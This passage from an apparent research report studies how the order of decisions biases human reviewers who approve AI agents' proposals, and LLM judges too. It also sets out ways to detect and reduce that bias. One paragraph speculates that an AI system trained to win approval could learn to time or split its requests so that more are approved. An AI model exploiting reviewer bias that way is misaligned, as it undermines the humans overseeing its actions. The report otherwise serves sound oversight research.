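A proposal's position in the batch affects its chance of acceptance separately from the previous decision. Li and Ding used the fitted coefficients to simulate batches of six proposals of nearly equal quality. Claude Haiku would accept the first 91% of the time, the second 42% and the later ones between 51% and 54%. The second proposal's rate is so low largely because it nearly always follows an acceptance. Gemini's acceptance rate would stay between 66% and 70% for all six. It judges the first proposal more strictly, which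 happens to lower acceptance about as much as earlier acceptances lower it, on average, for later proposals.

### Position within a single judgment

Order can also affect a model that judges only one item or one pair. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) compared systems that chose between texts. Jev favoured the text in second position in all three tasks, Clef showed almost no position preference, and Perplexity's preference changed direction from task to task. Because position effects differ this much, a correction that works for one model may make another worse.

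When a model scores one text on several criteria, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) rearranged the criteria for judging stories and summaries, and found that scores depended on the criterion's position in 58 of 60 tests. For GPT-OSS-20B, moving a criterion from its best to its worst position changed that criterion's average score by about a quarter of a point. The design varies position, so it can't show whether earlier scores caused the change.

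### Earlier grades for the same item

A model's prompt may also include a grade given to an earlier version of the item it is judging. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 20 fixed texts. The models scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a prior score. The researchers chose that score at random from below the pass mark, so it contained no information about the text.

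Adding this information lowered the share of texts that passed by 22 percentage points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and by 14 for GPT-4.1. The share fell by 3 to 9 points for four other models and did not clearly change for the remaining two. The effect was weakest for code reviews, where the average score fell by 0.05 points, compared with about 0.3 for creative writing, factual answers and summaries.

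The size of the prior score sometimes mattered less than its presence. In a closer test of GPT-4.1 on one piece of creative writing, showing a prior score lowered the average from 5.0 to about 4.4, and a prior score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9. But on a summary, each extra point in the prior score raised the new one by about 0.27 points, as anchoring would predict. The model may therefore have reacted partly to being told that the text had failed before. The attempt number could also have contributed, because the researchers did not test the score without it.

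Prior labels also affected choices between categories. GPT-4.1 re-examined 219 commercial messages that an earlier system had classified correctly. Its accuracy was 76% without a prior label and 68% when the researchers supplied a wrong one. The model corrected 22% of the earlier system's real mistakes when it was not given the mistaken label, and 11% when it was.

These judgments moved toward the earlier verdict, whereas Li and Ding's models tended to give the opposite of their previous verdict. This difference is understandable because an earlier verdict seems relevant to a text's quality only when it was about the same text. An agent that resubmits a rejected proposal could therefore face the opposite bias from one that submits an unrelated proposal next.

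Kapetanovic and colleagues chose the earlier judgment at random, which no study of professional reviewers has done. Researchers could use the same method to isolate the previous-decision effect in a model by keeping the previous proposal in the context, randomly recording that the model accepted or rejected it, and then asking for a decision on the next proposal. Any difference in the model's responses would come from the recorded decision, because the previous proposal's quality would be the same in both conditions.

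### Why a fresh context removes the influence of earlier grades

A language model's answer depends on its fixed parameters, the text in its context and some random variation. When a model grades 30 proposals in one context, each grade it writes becomes part of the context for the next, so the previous grade, Y(t − 1), can affect the current one, Y(t).

If the model instead grades each proposal in a separate request containing only the instructions and that proposal, earlier grades can't influence the result because they aren't in the request. This holds whatever caused the effect, whether contrast, anchoring or a mistaken belief about streaks. Human reviewers can't be isolated from earlier cases this way, because they still remember the last case after closing the file.

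The separation fails if other software reintroduces the earlier grade, for example through a saved memory, a session summary or a field that records the prior score. It also doesn't remove position effects within a single judgment or any link between the proposals.

Grading proposals separately also has drawbacks. Li and Ding note that a shared context avoids repeating the instructions for every proposal and lets the model compare each one with the others. A model that sees one proposal at a time must take its standard from the instructions alone, so vague instructions could still produce inconsistent decisions.

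## What arrival order could do to the approval of AI proposals

Without direct measurements of people who approve AI proposals, any estimate of the harm has to use numbers from other settings. The calculations and predictions below are projections of what would happen if these reviewers behaved like asylum judges, and there are good reasons to think they might not.

### A queue of 1,000 proposals

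Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of 1,000 proposals and is 3 percentage points less likely to approve a proposal after an approval than after a rejection (b = −0.03). This is close to the estimate of −3.3 points for same-day asylum cases of the same type. The reviewer then rejects 10.3% of proposals that follow an approval and 7.3% of those that follow a rejection. By the reversal-rate formula, the effect changes about 5.4 of the 1,000 decisions.

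Half of these are extra approvals, all among the 100 or so proposals that follow a rejection. The other half are extra rejections, spread over the 900 that follow an approval. A proposal that follows a rejection is therefore nine times as likely to have its outcome changed as one that follows an approval (2.7% against 0.3%), and the change is always towards approval. That is probably the more harmful direction, because an agent can usually ask again after a mistaken rejection, but rejecting its next request won't restore a database it was mistakenly allowed to delete.

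The same b has a larger effect when the approval rate is moderate. The table also includes the two approval rates Anthropic reported for Claude Code, 61% for plans and 97% for permission requests.

| Approval rate | Approved after an approval | Approved after a rejection | Decisions reversed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48.5% | 51.5% | 15 |
| 61% | 59.8% | 62.8% | 14 |
| 90% | 89.7% | 92.7% | 5 |
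| 97% | 96.9% | 99.9% | 2 |

The borrowed coefficient gives an implausible result in the last row, where a user would reject only about one in 1,000 of the requests that come right after a rejection. Assuming that the previous decision shifts the log-odds of approval by a constant amount may be more realistic. At an approval rate of 50%, a b of −0.03 is a shift of about 0.12. At 90%, the same shift gives a b of about −0.011 and reverses only 2 decisions in 1,000 instead of 5. The asylum judges with very high or low grant rates showed no effect, so the estimate of 5 in 1,000 is more likely to be too high than too low.

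### Why the harm gathers on borderline proposals

The effect would vary between proposals, which an average over all 1,000 doesn't show. Suppose the reviewer always approves 800 clearly good proposals and approves the other 200, which are borderline, half the time. The approval rate is still 90%. Since the previous decision can't change the outcome of the 800, an average effect of −3 points across all the proposals means an average effect of −15 points on the 200.

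A borderline proposal then has a 48.5% chance of approval if the previous proposal was approved and a 63.5% chance if it was rejected. There are still about 5 reversals in total, but all of them are now among the borderline proposals. About 20 of the 200 borderline proposals follow a rejection, and roughly one in seven of those 20 is approved when it would otherwise have been rejected.

Umpires' calls support the idea that the effect is concentrated in borderline cases, but they don't support an effect as large as 15 points. If the effect on the reviewer's borderline decisions were −3.5 points, as it is for umpires on borderline pitches, only about one decision in 1,000 would change.

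The net number of added mistakes would be smaller still. If the reviewer is right about 60% of borderline proposals, as umpires were about borderline pitches, even the 15-point effect would add about one mistake per 1,000 proposals. Whether that matters depends on what the borderline proposals are. One unclear request to delete files could do more damage than hundreds of routine requests combined.

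### Four arrival patterns

The theories differ on how earlier proposals would change the chance that a reviewer approves the same borderline proposal, as the table shows. A reviewer can reasonably learn from earlier proposals how reliable an agent is, so the effect in the last column is not a bias.

| What came before | Gambler's fallacy | Contrast | Anchoring | Learning about the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
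| A run of good proposals, all approved | Lower, unless the run is long | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| One plainly bad proposal, rejected | Higher | Much higher | Lower | Lower |
| A near-duplicate, rejected | Higher | Higher if the new version is better | Lower | Much lower, unless the fault is gone |
| A long pause | Effect fades | Effect fades | Effect fades | Effect lasts |

After a run of good proposals, contrast makes a borderline proposal look weak, while anchoring pulls the reviewer's judgment of it up towards their judgments of the last few proposals. The gambler's fallacy makes a bad proposal seem due, although long runs of good ones can easily happen by chance. If 90% of proposals are good and the quality of each doesn't depend on the others, ten in a row will all be good 35% of the time.

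The gambler's fallacy may be weaker in a queue of AI proposals. In *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events* (2020), Rao and Hastie found that people expected streaks to reverse when the outcomes came from a mechanical bingo cage with a known, fixed rate of 50%, but otherwise mostly updated their beliefs in a reasonable way. The published version (2023) describes six experiments with sequences of eight events, which came from a random device, a person pursuing a goal or a financial market. An AI agent is more like the person than the bingo cage, and its reviewer seldom knows its true success rate, whereas the loan officers knew that two-thirds of their pool was good. Contrast could be just as strong with AI proposals, because it doesn't require any belief about where they come from.

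*Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy* (2024) argues that people who learn from limited data rule out "streaky" explanations of a sequence sooner than "switchy" ones, so they expect a short streak to end but a long one to continue. A reviewer who is new to an agent might therefore show some negative dependence without misunderstanding chance.

**After one plainly bad proposal,** contrast should make a reviewer more likely to approve the next one, while anchoring should make approval less likely. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) describes anchoring as adjusting too little from a starting value, because adjusting takes effort and people tend to stop at the first plausible answer. On a borderline proposal both verdicts are plausible, so a reviewer may repeat the last verdict.

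Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley (2022) open *AI-Moderated Decision-Making* with a similar case, in which a reviewer admits an average applicant after just seeing many unqualified ones. They call this anchoring, but this report calls it contrast. Their data don't clearly show it. In 26,174 graduate admissions decisions, the number of decisions since the last yes correlated at −0.25 with the current decision, so a yes was less likely the longer a reviewer had gone without one, which is positive dependence. Pooling strict and lenient reviewers would produce this pattern even if no decision affected the next, and these reviewers could also read the files in any order they liked.

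The effect may be stronger among near-duplicate proposals, since in the asylum records a previous grant mattered about three times as much when both applicants came from the same country. But those were separate claims by different people, whereas two nearly identical proposals are often the same request, sent again after a rejection. The reviewer should reject the request again if nothing important has changed and approve it if the agent has fixed the fault. Contrast could make a slightly improved version look better than it is, while anchoring could lead the reviewer to reject a version that is now sound.

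Agents may produce many such near-duplicates. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers into a conversation, either as the model's own earlier reply or as the user's suggestion, and then asked for a solution again. The performance of models such as GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding, partly because the models repeated the mistake. Models also tended to repeat a correct solution when others were possible. Nobody told the models in these tests that the earlier answer was wrong, so an agent that gets a rejection with a reason may do better.

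**After a long pause,** the biases should weaken, as they did between interviews held at least an hour apart. Even a short interruption may be enough. Chen and colleagues found that the umpires' bias was −1.5 points for consecutive called pitches and −0.9 for all called pitches, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Consecutive calls made up about 60% of the sample, so the bias must have been close to zero when a pitch that needed no call came in between. The umpire was still watching the game during that pitch, so this shows the effect of an interruption, not of rest.

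What a reviewer learns about an agent should still apply after an overnight break, unless someone has changed the agent. If the previous day's decisions still affect the next morning's, the effect is therefore more likely to come from learning than from contrast or the gambler's fallacy.

### Proposals from one agent share a source

Unlike in the asylum courts, where a judge learns almost nothing about one applicant's claim from a stranger's earlier claim, the failure of one AI proposal is evidence about the next one from the same system. This is the main difference between the two settings. Both proposals come from the same model, often with the same instructions and the same misunderstanding of the task.

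Suppose a reviewer's experience with an agent amounts to nine successes and one failure. The expected success rate for the next proposal is then 90%. A success would raise the rate to 91% (ten in eleven), and a failure would lower it to 82% (nine in eleven).

A reviewer who commits the gambler's fallacy can draw the opposite conclusion from the same ten outcomes as someone learning about the agent. In the urn model, the reviewer imagines nine good balls and one bad one and removes each ball as it is drawn, so every good draw makes a bad one seem more likely next. Someone learning about the agent in effect puts the ball back and adds another of the same kind, which raises the expected chance of another good draw.

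| How the reviewer reasons | Expected success rate after a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Gambler's fallacy, urn of ten | 89% | 100% |
| Proposals treated as unrelated | 90% | 90% |
| Learning about the agent | 91% | 82% |
| Learning, with failures counted 2.5 times | 91% | 72% |

These expectations can justifiably change a decision, so some positive dependence is rational. Suppose a proposal contains a warning sign that is three times as common in bad proposals as in good ones. After a success, the odds that the proposal is good are 10 to 1 before the reviewer notices the sign and 10 to 3 afterwards, a probability of 77%. After a failure, the odds are 9 to 2 before and 9 to 6 afterwards, a probability of 60%. A reviewer who requires a 70% probability that a proposal is good should approve it in the first case and reject it in the second.

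Umpires must not use the count in this way, but no such rule stops a reviewer from considering an AI agent's record when judging its proposals. The reviewer's job is to stop bad actions, and the record is legitimate evidence about which actions are bad.

### How much to learn from a failure

The calculation for nine successes and one failure is a simple case of the model in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020). The model represents trust as a Beta distribution with mean α / (α + β). Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who worked with four simulated drones and reported their trust after each of 100 trials. Its typical error was 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

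For most participants, a failure counted more than a success. The last row of the table above uses a ratio of 2.5 to 1, from an illustration by Guo and Yang. A reviewer who weighed failures and successes at that ratio would react to a failure about twice as strongly as the record justifies. Their trust in an agent that succeeds 90% of the time would settle at about 78%.

A reviewer should also learn less from each new outcome as the record grows. With equal weights, the expected success rate is 1/(n + 1) higher after a success than after a failure, where n is the number of earlier outcomes. That gap is about 9 percentage points after ten outcomes but only 1 point after a hundred, so one failure should matter little to someone who knows the agent well. But people may not behave that way. In a table-clearing task with a robot, *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018)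 found that people seemed to lose more trust after a failure when their trust had been higher. If high trust comes from a long good record, one bad proposal could make a reviewer too strict for a while.

This formula assumes that the agent's success rate is constant. If one failure makes another more likely, even a reviewer with a long record should become more careful after a rejection. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether errors lead to more errors by asking language models to keep a running total over many turns. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as they inserted a larger share of errors into the record of the model's earlier answers. Larger models were no less affected, but models that reasoned before answering were unaffected.

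The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning solves the problem more generally. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites both the finding by Sinha and colleagues and a 2025 study in which models that took a wrong turn in a conversation did not recover. Nam and colleagues saw large drops in a group of models that included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before answering. The tasks may explain the difference, because a model can copy an earlier wrong answer to the same problem, whereas a mistake in an earlier sum gives it no information about the next number to add. A failed proposal should therefore worry a reviewer most if the next one comes from the same conversation and addresses the same problem.

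People may also misjudge how long a bad patch will last. In Rabin and Vayanos's model, someone with the gambler's fallacy who watches a source whose quality changes reacts too little to short streaks and too much to longer ones. A reviewer with this bias would be slow to notice that an agent had started making bad proposals and, after a longer run of them, too quick to assume that everything it proposed was bad.

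A rejection shows only that the reviewer thought a proposal was bad. If the reviewer was wrong but counts the rejection as a failure by the agent, another mistaken rejection becomes more likely. The results of running an action are better evidence, but the reviewer sees them only for approved actions.

### How a coefficient of zero can hide a bias

Some positive dependence is justified, so a b of zero doesn't show that a reviewer is unbiased. Suppose an agent's failures cluster enough that a careful reviewer would be 3 percentage points more likely to approve after an approval than after a rejection. At an overall approval rate of 90%, that reviewer would approve 90.3% of proposals after an approval and 87.3% after a rejection.

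If the reviewer also has a bias of −3 points, the two effects cancel, and the reviewer approves 90% of proposals whatever the previous decision was. The regression shows no effect of the previous decision, but the reviewer still approves 2.7 more of every 100 proposals that follow a rejection than the evidence warrants. The bias reverses about 5 decisions in 1,000, as in the first queue. A positive b can also hide a bias if it is smaller than the agent's record justifies.

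### Who sets the order

Asylum judges took cases in the order in which unconnected people had filed them. A reviewer may also take an AI agent's requests in order of arrival, but the agent's own work determines that order. Anthropic explains that Claude Code, outside its automatic mode, asks for approval before it runs commands or modifies files, so its requests arrive in the order of its steps. Agents often inspect a system before changing it, so a consequential request probably tends to follow a run of harmless ones.

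Running several agents at once mixes their requests. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually has three or four sessions open at once. If four equally active sessions sent requests to one queue at random, three out of four requests would come right after a request from a different session. The previous request would then be less useful for judging the next, and a reviewer who became stricter with one session because another had failed would usually be making a mistake. The gambler's fallacy should also be weaker in a mixed queue if Rabin and Vayanos are right to assume that people expect reversals only among outcomes from the same source. Contrast could still carry over from one session to another.

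An organisation may instead sort proposals by a priority score, such as estimated risk. If the riskiest come first, each proposal tends to follow a slightly worse one, so contrast would make the proposals look better than they are. Sorting from safest to riskiest would make them look worse. Either order puts borderline proposals next to one another, where an earlier decision can most easily change the next.

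The AI system making the proposals may have the most control over their order, since it can decide when to ask and how to divide a task into separate requests. In an experiment by Echterhoff and colleagues, choosing the order in which people saw items changed their decisions, in that case to make them more accurate. If developers train the system to win approval, training could favour whatever order produces more approvals, even if the system did not intend this and nobody planned or noticed it.

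## Ways to detect and reduce the effect in a review queue

An organisation can check its review queue for the previous-decision effect if its log records, for each proposal, the reviewer, the decision, the time of the decision, the proposal's place in the order the reviewer saw, and a measure of merit that doesn't come from that reviewer. The log should also record which agent sent the proposal and whether the reviewer has already rejected an earlier version, because either can cause the merits of neighbouring proposals to be correlated.

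Exact times matter because detecting the effect requires knowing the order of decisions. Chen and colleagues had to leave out asylum decisions that shared a time stamp, because nobody could tell which came first. A reviewer who approves several proposals with one click creates the same problem.

Merit is harder to record. The results of an approved action give some evidence of its merit, but a rejected action has no results, so someone would have to judge a random sample of both kinds again without seeing the first verdict. An analysis could also control for the recent approval rate of other reviewers of the same agent, to account for changes in the merit of its actions. Chen and colleagues accounted for changes in the strength of asylum claims in a similar way, by controlling for how often other judges in the same court had just granted asylum.

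A decision can also affect whether another proposal arrives, since an agent may stop work after a rejection. David and colleagues developed a method for emergency departments that accounts for this by measuring a decision's effect only on later cases that arrive.

### How many decisions it takes

In the simple regression, the standard error of b is about 1/√n, where n is the number of decisions that follow another decision. The approval rate cancels out, because the current and previous decisions vary equally. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 to reach significance, plus 0.84 so that four estimates in five do). The sample needed is therefore

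n = (2.8 / b)²

Detecting an effect of 1 percentage point takes about 78,000 decisions, compared with about 8,700 for 3 points and 1,200 for 8 points. An estimate from a log of 1,000 decisions has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so finding no effect in that log is only weak evidence that there is none.

A high approval rate makes detection harder because the effect is probably smaller. If an effect of 3 points at an approval rate of 50% shrinks to 1.1 points at 90%, as in the log-odds calculation above, the sample needed rises to about 65,000 decisions. A reviewer who handles 50 proposals a day would take five years to make that many. Pooling several reviewers is quicker, but differences in their leniency again create a spurious positive dependence between decisions.

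A good measure of merit reduces the number of decisions needed to detect the effect. If the order is random and merit explains half of the variation in decisions, half as many are enough. Correlated errors within a reviewer's decisions can raise that number.

### Planting proposals of known quality

Adding test items to the queue gives a better estimate of the bias than an ordinary log does. If software inserts the same borderline proposal at random positions, its merit is constant and unrelated to the proposals around it. In an ordinary log, a reviewer who rejects a proposal and then approves a corrected version can appear biased even though the proposal improved.

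Even when test items appear at random positions, the reviewer's previous decision isn't random. Someone in a lenient mood will tend to approve both the previous proposal and the test item. Planting proposals in pairs avoids this problem. The software randomly chooses a plainly good or plainly bad proposal and follows it with the borderline test item. Nearly every reviewer will approve the good proposal and reject the bad one, so the previous decision is in effect random. The test measures the combined influence of the previous proposal and the decision on it, so it can't be used to distinguish contrast from the gambler's fallacy.

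The first proposal should appear to come from a different agent, so that reasonable distrust after a failure doesn't hide a bias.

If reviewers approve the borderline proposal about half the time, the formula for n also gives the number of pairs. An effect of 3.5 points, like the umpires' on borderline pitches, would take 6,400 pairs to detect. An effect of 15 points would take about 350, so planting borderline items is efficient if the effect on them is large.

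Planted items are already common in other kinds of work. Airport security staff routinely see simulated threats among their X-ray images (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*). Organisers of essay grading for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, can insert calibration essays and tell graders when their marks deviate (Wang and Pananjady, 2022, *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*).

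A proposal planted in a review queue must look real, and approving it must have no effect. Planting too many obviously bad proposals could also change reviewers' standards, just as changing the share of blue dots changed which dots people called blue.

### The evidence for each remedy

Most of the proposed remedies have support only from research on a related problem. Several also delay the review of proposals, which may be impractical when an agent can't continue without an answer.

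| Remedy | Closest evidence | Must proposals wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | Reasoning, not a trial | Yes, until there is a batch |
| Second reviewer, different order | Large trial in cancer screening, aimed at fatigue | Yes |
| Pauses between similar cases | Coin bets and comparisons of real cases | Yes |
| More time per case | Correlation among loan officers | Briefly |
| Pay for accuracy | Experiment with loan officers | No |
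| Practice with feedback | Experiment with managers | No |
| Written criteria | Interview records with no comparison group | No |
| Side-by-side comparison | Experiment on gender stereotypes | Yes |
| Statistical correction | Experiments on the size of circles | Yes, until all the scores are in |

### Random order and a second reviewer

Shuffling a batch gives every proposal the same chance of an unlucky position. It also prevents an agent or a priority score from determining the order. But the previous decision still influences the next one, and the expected share of reversals stays the same if b and the approval rate don't change. Wang and Pananjady point out that a single competition uses only one of the possible orders, so fairness on average does little to help someone who drew a bad position. Shuffling is also impossible when one proposal depends on the result of another.

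If a second reviewer sees the batch in a different order, the two reviewers will usually have judged different proposals just before each one. The order is then less likely to lead both to the same mistake, and a third person can settle their disagreements.

In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested whether two readers detect more breast cancer when they review mammograms in opposite orders. Two readers examined the mammograms of each of 1.19 million women screened in England, in batches with a median size of 35. A computer randomly assigned each batch to be read in the same order or in opposite orders. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when the orders were opposite and 0.87% when they were the same. They disagreed on 3.43% and 3.48% of women, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant.

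The trial aimed to stop both readers from losing concentration at the same point in a batch. It could hardly have detected a previous-decision effect, because readers called back only about 4% of women for further tests. If calling one woman back changed the next woman's chance of being called back by 3 percentage points, reading in opposite orders would raise the disagreement rate by less than 0.01 percentage points, well within the trial's margin of error of about 0.07. Only 16 of the 46 screening centres had software designed to hide the first reader's decision from the second, and second readers who saw that decision may have disagreed less often. The result is therefore evidence against reversing the order to reduce fatigue in screening, but it doesn't show whether a different order would help reviewers who approve about half of their cases.

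Checking every decision twice takes a lot of work, so an organisation might recheck only borderline approvals that came right after a rejection. In the earlier queue with 200 borderline proposals, the reviewer approves about 13 of those that follow a rejection, so a second person could cover all the extra approvals by rechecking only those 13. This wouldn't catch the extra rejections, which are spread over many more proposals. Nobody appears to have tested this approach.

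### Pauses and more time

Interviewers' votes affected one another less when more time separated them, and people bet less on a reversal after a pause between coin flips. But reviewers can also flag more cases right after a break. Taylor-Phillips and Jenkinson's team examined data on about 1.07 million women from the screening trial. Just after a break of at least 20 minutes, readers called back 4.66% of women. This fell to 3.99% by the 40th woman and 3.24% by the 200th. The cancer detection rate did not change, so most of the extra callbacks after a break were false alarms.

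Readers chose their own breaks, but callbacks fell during sessions of every length. They also fell whether readers started from the front or the back of the batch, so the mix of cases can't explain the pattern. If AI reviewers behaved the same way, frequent breaks would weaken the influence of the last decision but make the reviewer stricter just after each break.

Another option is to place a different kind of proposal between two similar ones. The effect was larger when consecutive asylum applicants came from the same country, which suggests that this could help. But nobody there separated similar cases on purpose, so the comparison doesn't test the remedy.

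Loan officers who spent longer on a file relied less on the decision before it, but they chose how long to spend, so the extra time may not have caused the difference. More time doesn't always mean more care. The mammogram readers took an average of 74 seconds per woman at the start of a session and 55 seconds by the 200th, and their overall accuracy improved. A minimum viewing time might slow reviewers down without making them examine each case more carefully.

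### Pay and recognition for accuracy

Paying reviewers for accuracy has the most direct evidence of reducing the effect, because researchers randomly assigned the loan officers' pay schemes. It nearly removed the effect but didn't make decisions more accurate, so an organisation shouldn't expect consistency and accuracy to improve together.

Paying reviewers for accuracy requires knowing the right answer for both rejected and approved proposals. An organisation that discovers only harmful approvals in effect pays reviewers to reject. Scoring reviewers on planted proposals, whose right answers are known in advance, could be fairer.

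Recognizing reviewers for accuracy may reduce the effect less than paying them for it. Loan officers on flat pay still showed the effect, even though their banks might learn how accurate they had been. Every officer in the experiment faced that possibility, so the results can't show whether recognition helped at all.

### Warnings, practice and correction

Telling people about a bias often does little to reduce it. Latham, Wexley and Pursell, in *Training Managers to Minimize Rating Errors in the Observation of Behavior*, describe a 1973 experiment in which students still showed contrast effects after a warning, and also when they had a preset standard to compare applicants with. Their ratings changed substantially only after an intensive workshop in which they rated applicants on video and immediately learned how accurate they were.

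Latham and colleagues then tested training on 60 managers at a large company. They randomly assigned 20 to a workshop, 20 to a group discussion of rating errors and 20 to no training. In the workshop, managers rated applicants on video, compared their ratings and discussed the reasons. One exercise presented two highly qualified applicants for an accounting job and then an average one.

Six months later, all the managers rated the same average applicant on a nine-point scale. Half had just seen a strong applicant and half a weak one.

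| Training | Average rating after a strong applicant | After a weak applicant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| Group discussion | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Workshop | 5.8 | 5.9 |

Without training, the previous applicant changed the rating by 3.5 points. Six months after the workshop, the difference was 0.1. Such a lasting improvement is encouraging, but each average comes from only ten managers, and the 95% confidence interval for the workshop group still includes a contrast effect of almost two points. The managers also rated videos much like those used in training, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have judged real applicants during a busy day.

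The group discussion also seemed to help, since the difference of 0.7 points in that group was not statistically significant. But training against one error can leave people open to another. In a different test, the managers in that group gave too much weight to the last thing an applicant did.

Warnings failed in the blue-dot experiment too. None of these experiments showed people their own streaks. Doing so might backfire, because a reviewer who sees five approvals in a row may reject the next proposal to break the streak. It could be safer to show reviewers how often they approved identical test items after an approval and after a rejection.

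The evidence for correcting reviewers immediately, while they work, is weaker. Umpires seemed to respond to having calls overturned, but the response was no longer detectable in the next game, and their bias toward the home team remained after years of training. In a review queue, an organisation could correct reviewers immediately on planted proposals because it knows the right answers. But the correction might influence the next decision, so the organisation should measure the bias from earlier decisions before it starts giving feedback.

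### Written criteria

Clear rules should make reviewers less likely to compare a case with the last one, because they can apply a rule such as "reject any command that deletes files outside the project" without thinking about earlier proposals. These rules help only with the borderline cases they make clear.

Mills found in *The Contrast Effect in a Competency Based Situational Interview* that even a detailed scoring system did not prevent contrast. A British airline asked every applicant for cabin crew the same questions, and pairs of assessors scored six competencies, such as communication and self-control, from −1 to 5, where 2 meant a minimum acceptable answer. Across 237 interviews, applicants were less likely to be offered a job when the previous applicant had scored higher (a correlation of −0.145).

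That correlation is small, and the interviews were not in random order. A harsh or lenient team would have pushed the correlation upward, so the true contrast effect may be larger. There was no comparison group without the scoring system, so the data can't show whether the criteria reduced contrast. The airline also had no fixed pass mark, which left assessors some discretion in the final decision. But discretion can't fully explain such effects, because umpires have a precisely defined strike zone and are still less likely to make the same call twice in a row.

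### Comparing proposals side by side

Reviewers could also judge several proposals together, so that they compare each one with the whole set and not just with the one before it. *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman, 2012) tested this kind of comparison as a remedy for gender stereotypes. In the study, 554 people played employers and were paid according to how well their chosen candidate later did at arithmetic or word puzzles. They could pick a candidate whose earlier score they knew, or take someone at random from a pool with an average score of 10. Some employers saw one candidate, who had scored 9 or 10. Others saw a man and a woman together, one with each score.

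About 51% of employers chose the lower-scoring candidate when they saw that person alone, compared with 8% when they also saw a better one. The difference was largest in arithmetic. Employers who saw only one candidate chose a man with a score of 9 more often than a woman with a score of 10 (65% against 44%). When employers saw both, 57% chose the woman and 3% chose the man.

Employers who saw two candidates had three options instead of two, which explains part of the drop from 51% to 8%. Choosing at random would have given 50% with two options and 33% with three. But 8% is far below 33%, so comparing candidates clearly helped employers use the scores.

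The experiment did not test order effects, and choosing the best candidate is different from approving every safe proposal, since all ten proposals in a group may deserve approval, or none may. A borderline proposal may also look better than it should beside several bad ones, so in joint review, reviewers could end up contrasting each proposal with the group instead of with the last case. Joint review seems best suited to choosing between alternatives, such as two plans from an agent for the same task. Reviewers would still need a fixed standard for separate actions.

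### Correcting the scores afterwards

Wang and Pananjady try to correct the scores rather than change the reviewer's behaviour. They observe that someone who scores items in sequence doesn't know what will come later. A sensible person will therefore give the first item a middling score and use more of the scale as they learn about the rest.

In their model, the score of the item in position t is

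score = r / (t + 1) + error

where r is the item's rank among the items seen so far, with 1 for the worst. The first item always has rank 1, so its score is 1/2 apart from error, however good it is. The second gets 1/3 if it is worse than the first and 2/3 if it is better. If the order is random and the person knows nothing about the items in advance, these scores are the best possible estimates of each item's place in the final ranking, in the sense that they have the smallest average squared error.

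The algorithm works backwards from each score to a rank, then inserts the item at that place in a growing list. Suppose three items arrive and there is no error. A is the worst, B is the best and C is in between.

| Item | Rank so far | Score | List after insertion, worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 1 | 1/2 | A |
| B | 2 of 2 | 2/3 | A, B |
| C | 2 of 3 | 2/4 | A, C, B |

A and C have the same raw score, 0.50, although C is better. The algorithm compares the third item's score with the possible scores of 1/4, 2/4 and 3/4. C's score matches 2/4, so C must be second of three, between A and B. If an error had raised C's score to 0.55, 2/4 would still be the closest and the order would be the same.

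With more items, the raw scores can reverse the true order. Suppose the worst of five items comes first, followed by the three best and then the second worst. The last item gets 2/6, or 0.33, which is below the first item's 0.50. Wang and Pananjady showed 50 online workers circles in this order and asked them to score each by size. Of the 25 who correctly remembered that the last circle was larger than the first, 16 gave scores that did not match what they remembered.

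An experienced reviewer already has some idea of what to expect. The algorithm represents this by replacing t + 1 with n₀ + t + 1, where n₀ is the number of earlier items the reviewer is assumed to have seen. The larger n₀ is, the less the algorithm changes the raw ranking.

Wang and Pananjady tested the correction on three sets of scores from online workers:

- In the first, 240 workers scored five circles, with two workers for each of the 120 possible orders. Ranking the circles by their raw scores worked well, and the algorithm overcorrected, especially when n₀ was small.
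- In the second, 50 workers scored ten circles. The same large circles got an average of 8.99 out of 10 after a series of small ones and 6.78 after a series of large ones. The algorithm reduced the ranking error when n₀ was 5 or 10, but the error was still high when n₀ was zero.
- In the third, which included the order with the reversed scores, 100 workers each scored five circles. The algorithm did better than the raw scores for several values of n₀.

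The correction helped when the researchers had arranged the circles in a misleading order, but not on average across all orders. Its success also depends on n₀, which an organisation would have to estimate. Wang and Pananjady suggest using the corrected ranking to identify cases that need another look, not to replace the original scores.

The method can't be applied directly to yes-or-no decisions. A score of 0.50 for the third item shows that it ranks second of three, but an approval shows only that a proposal was good enough. If ten proposals in a row are approved, the algorithm can't use those approvals to rank them. Even a perfect ranking would not show where to set the cutoff between safe and unsafe proposals.

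The algorithm can revise an early item's rank when later ones arrive, but by then an agent may have carried out the action the reviewer approved. The model also describes how reviewers compare an item with everything they have seen so far, and leaves out any separate effect of the last score or decision. An organisation could still ask reviewers to score each proposal's risk before deciding, delay those that can wait, and recheck the ones whose corrected rank differs most from their raw rank. If an action is irreversible and can't wait, any correction has to happen before the reviewer approves it.
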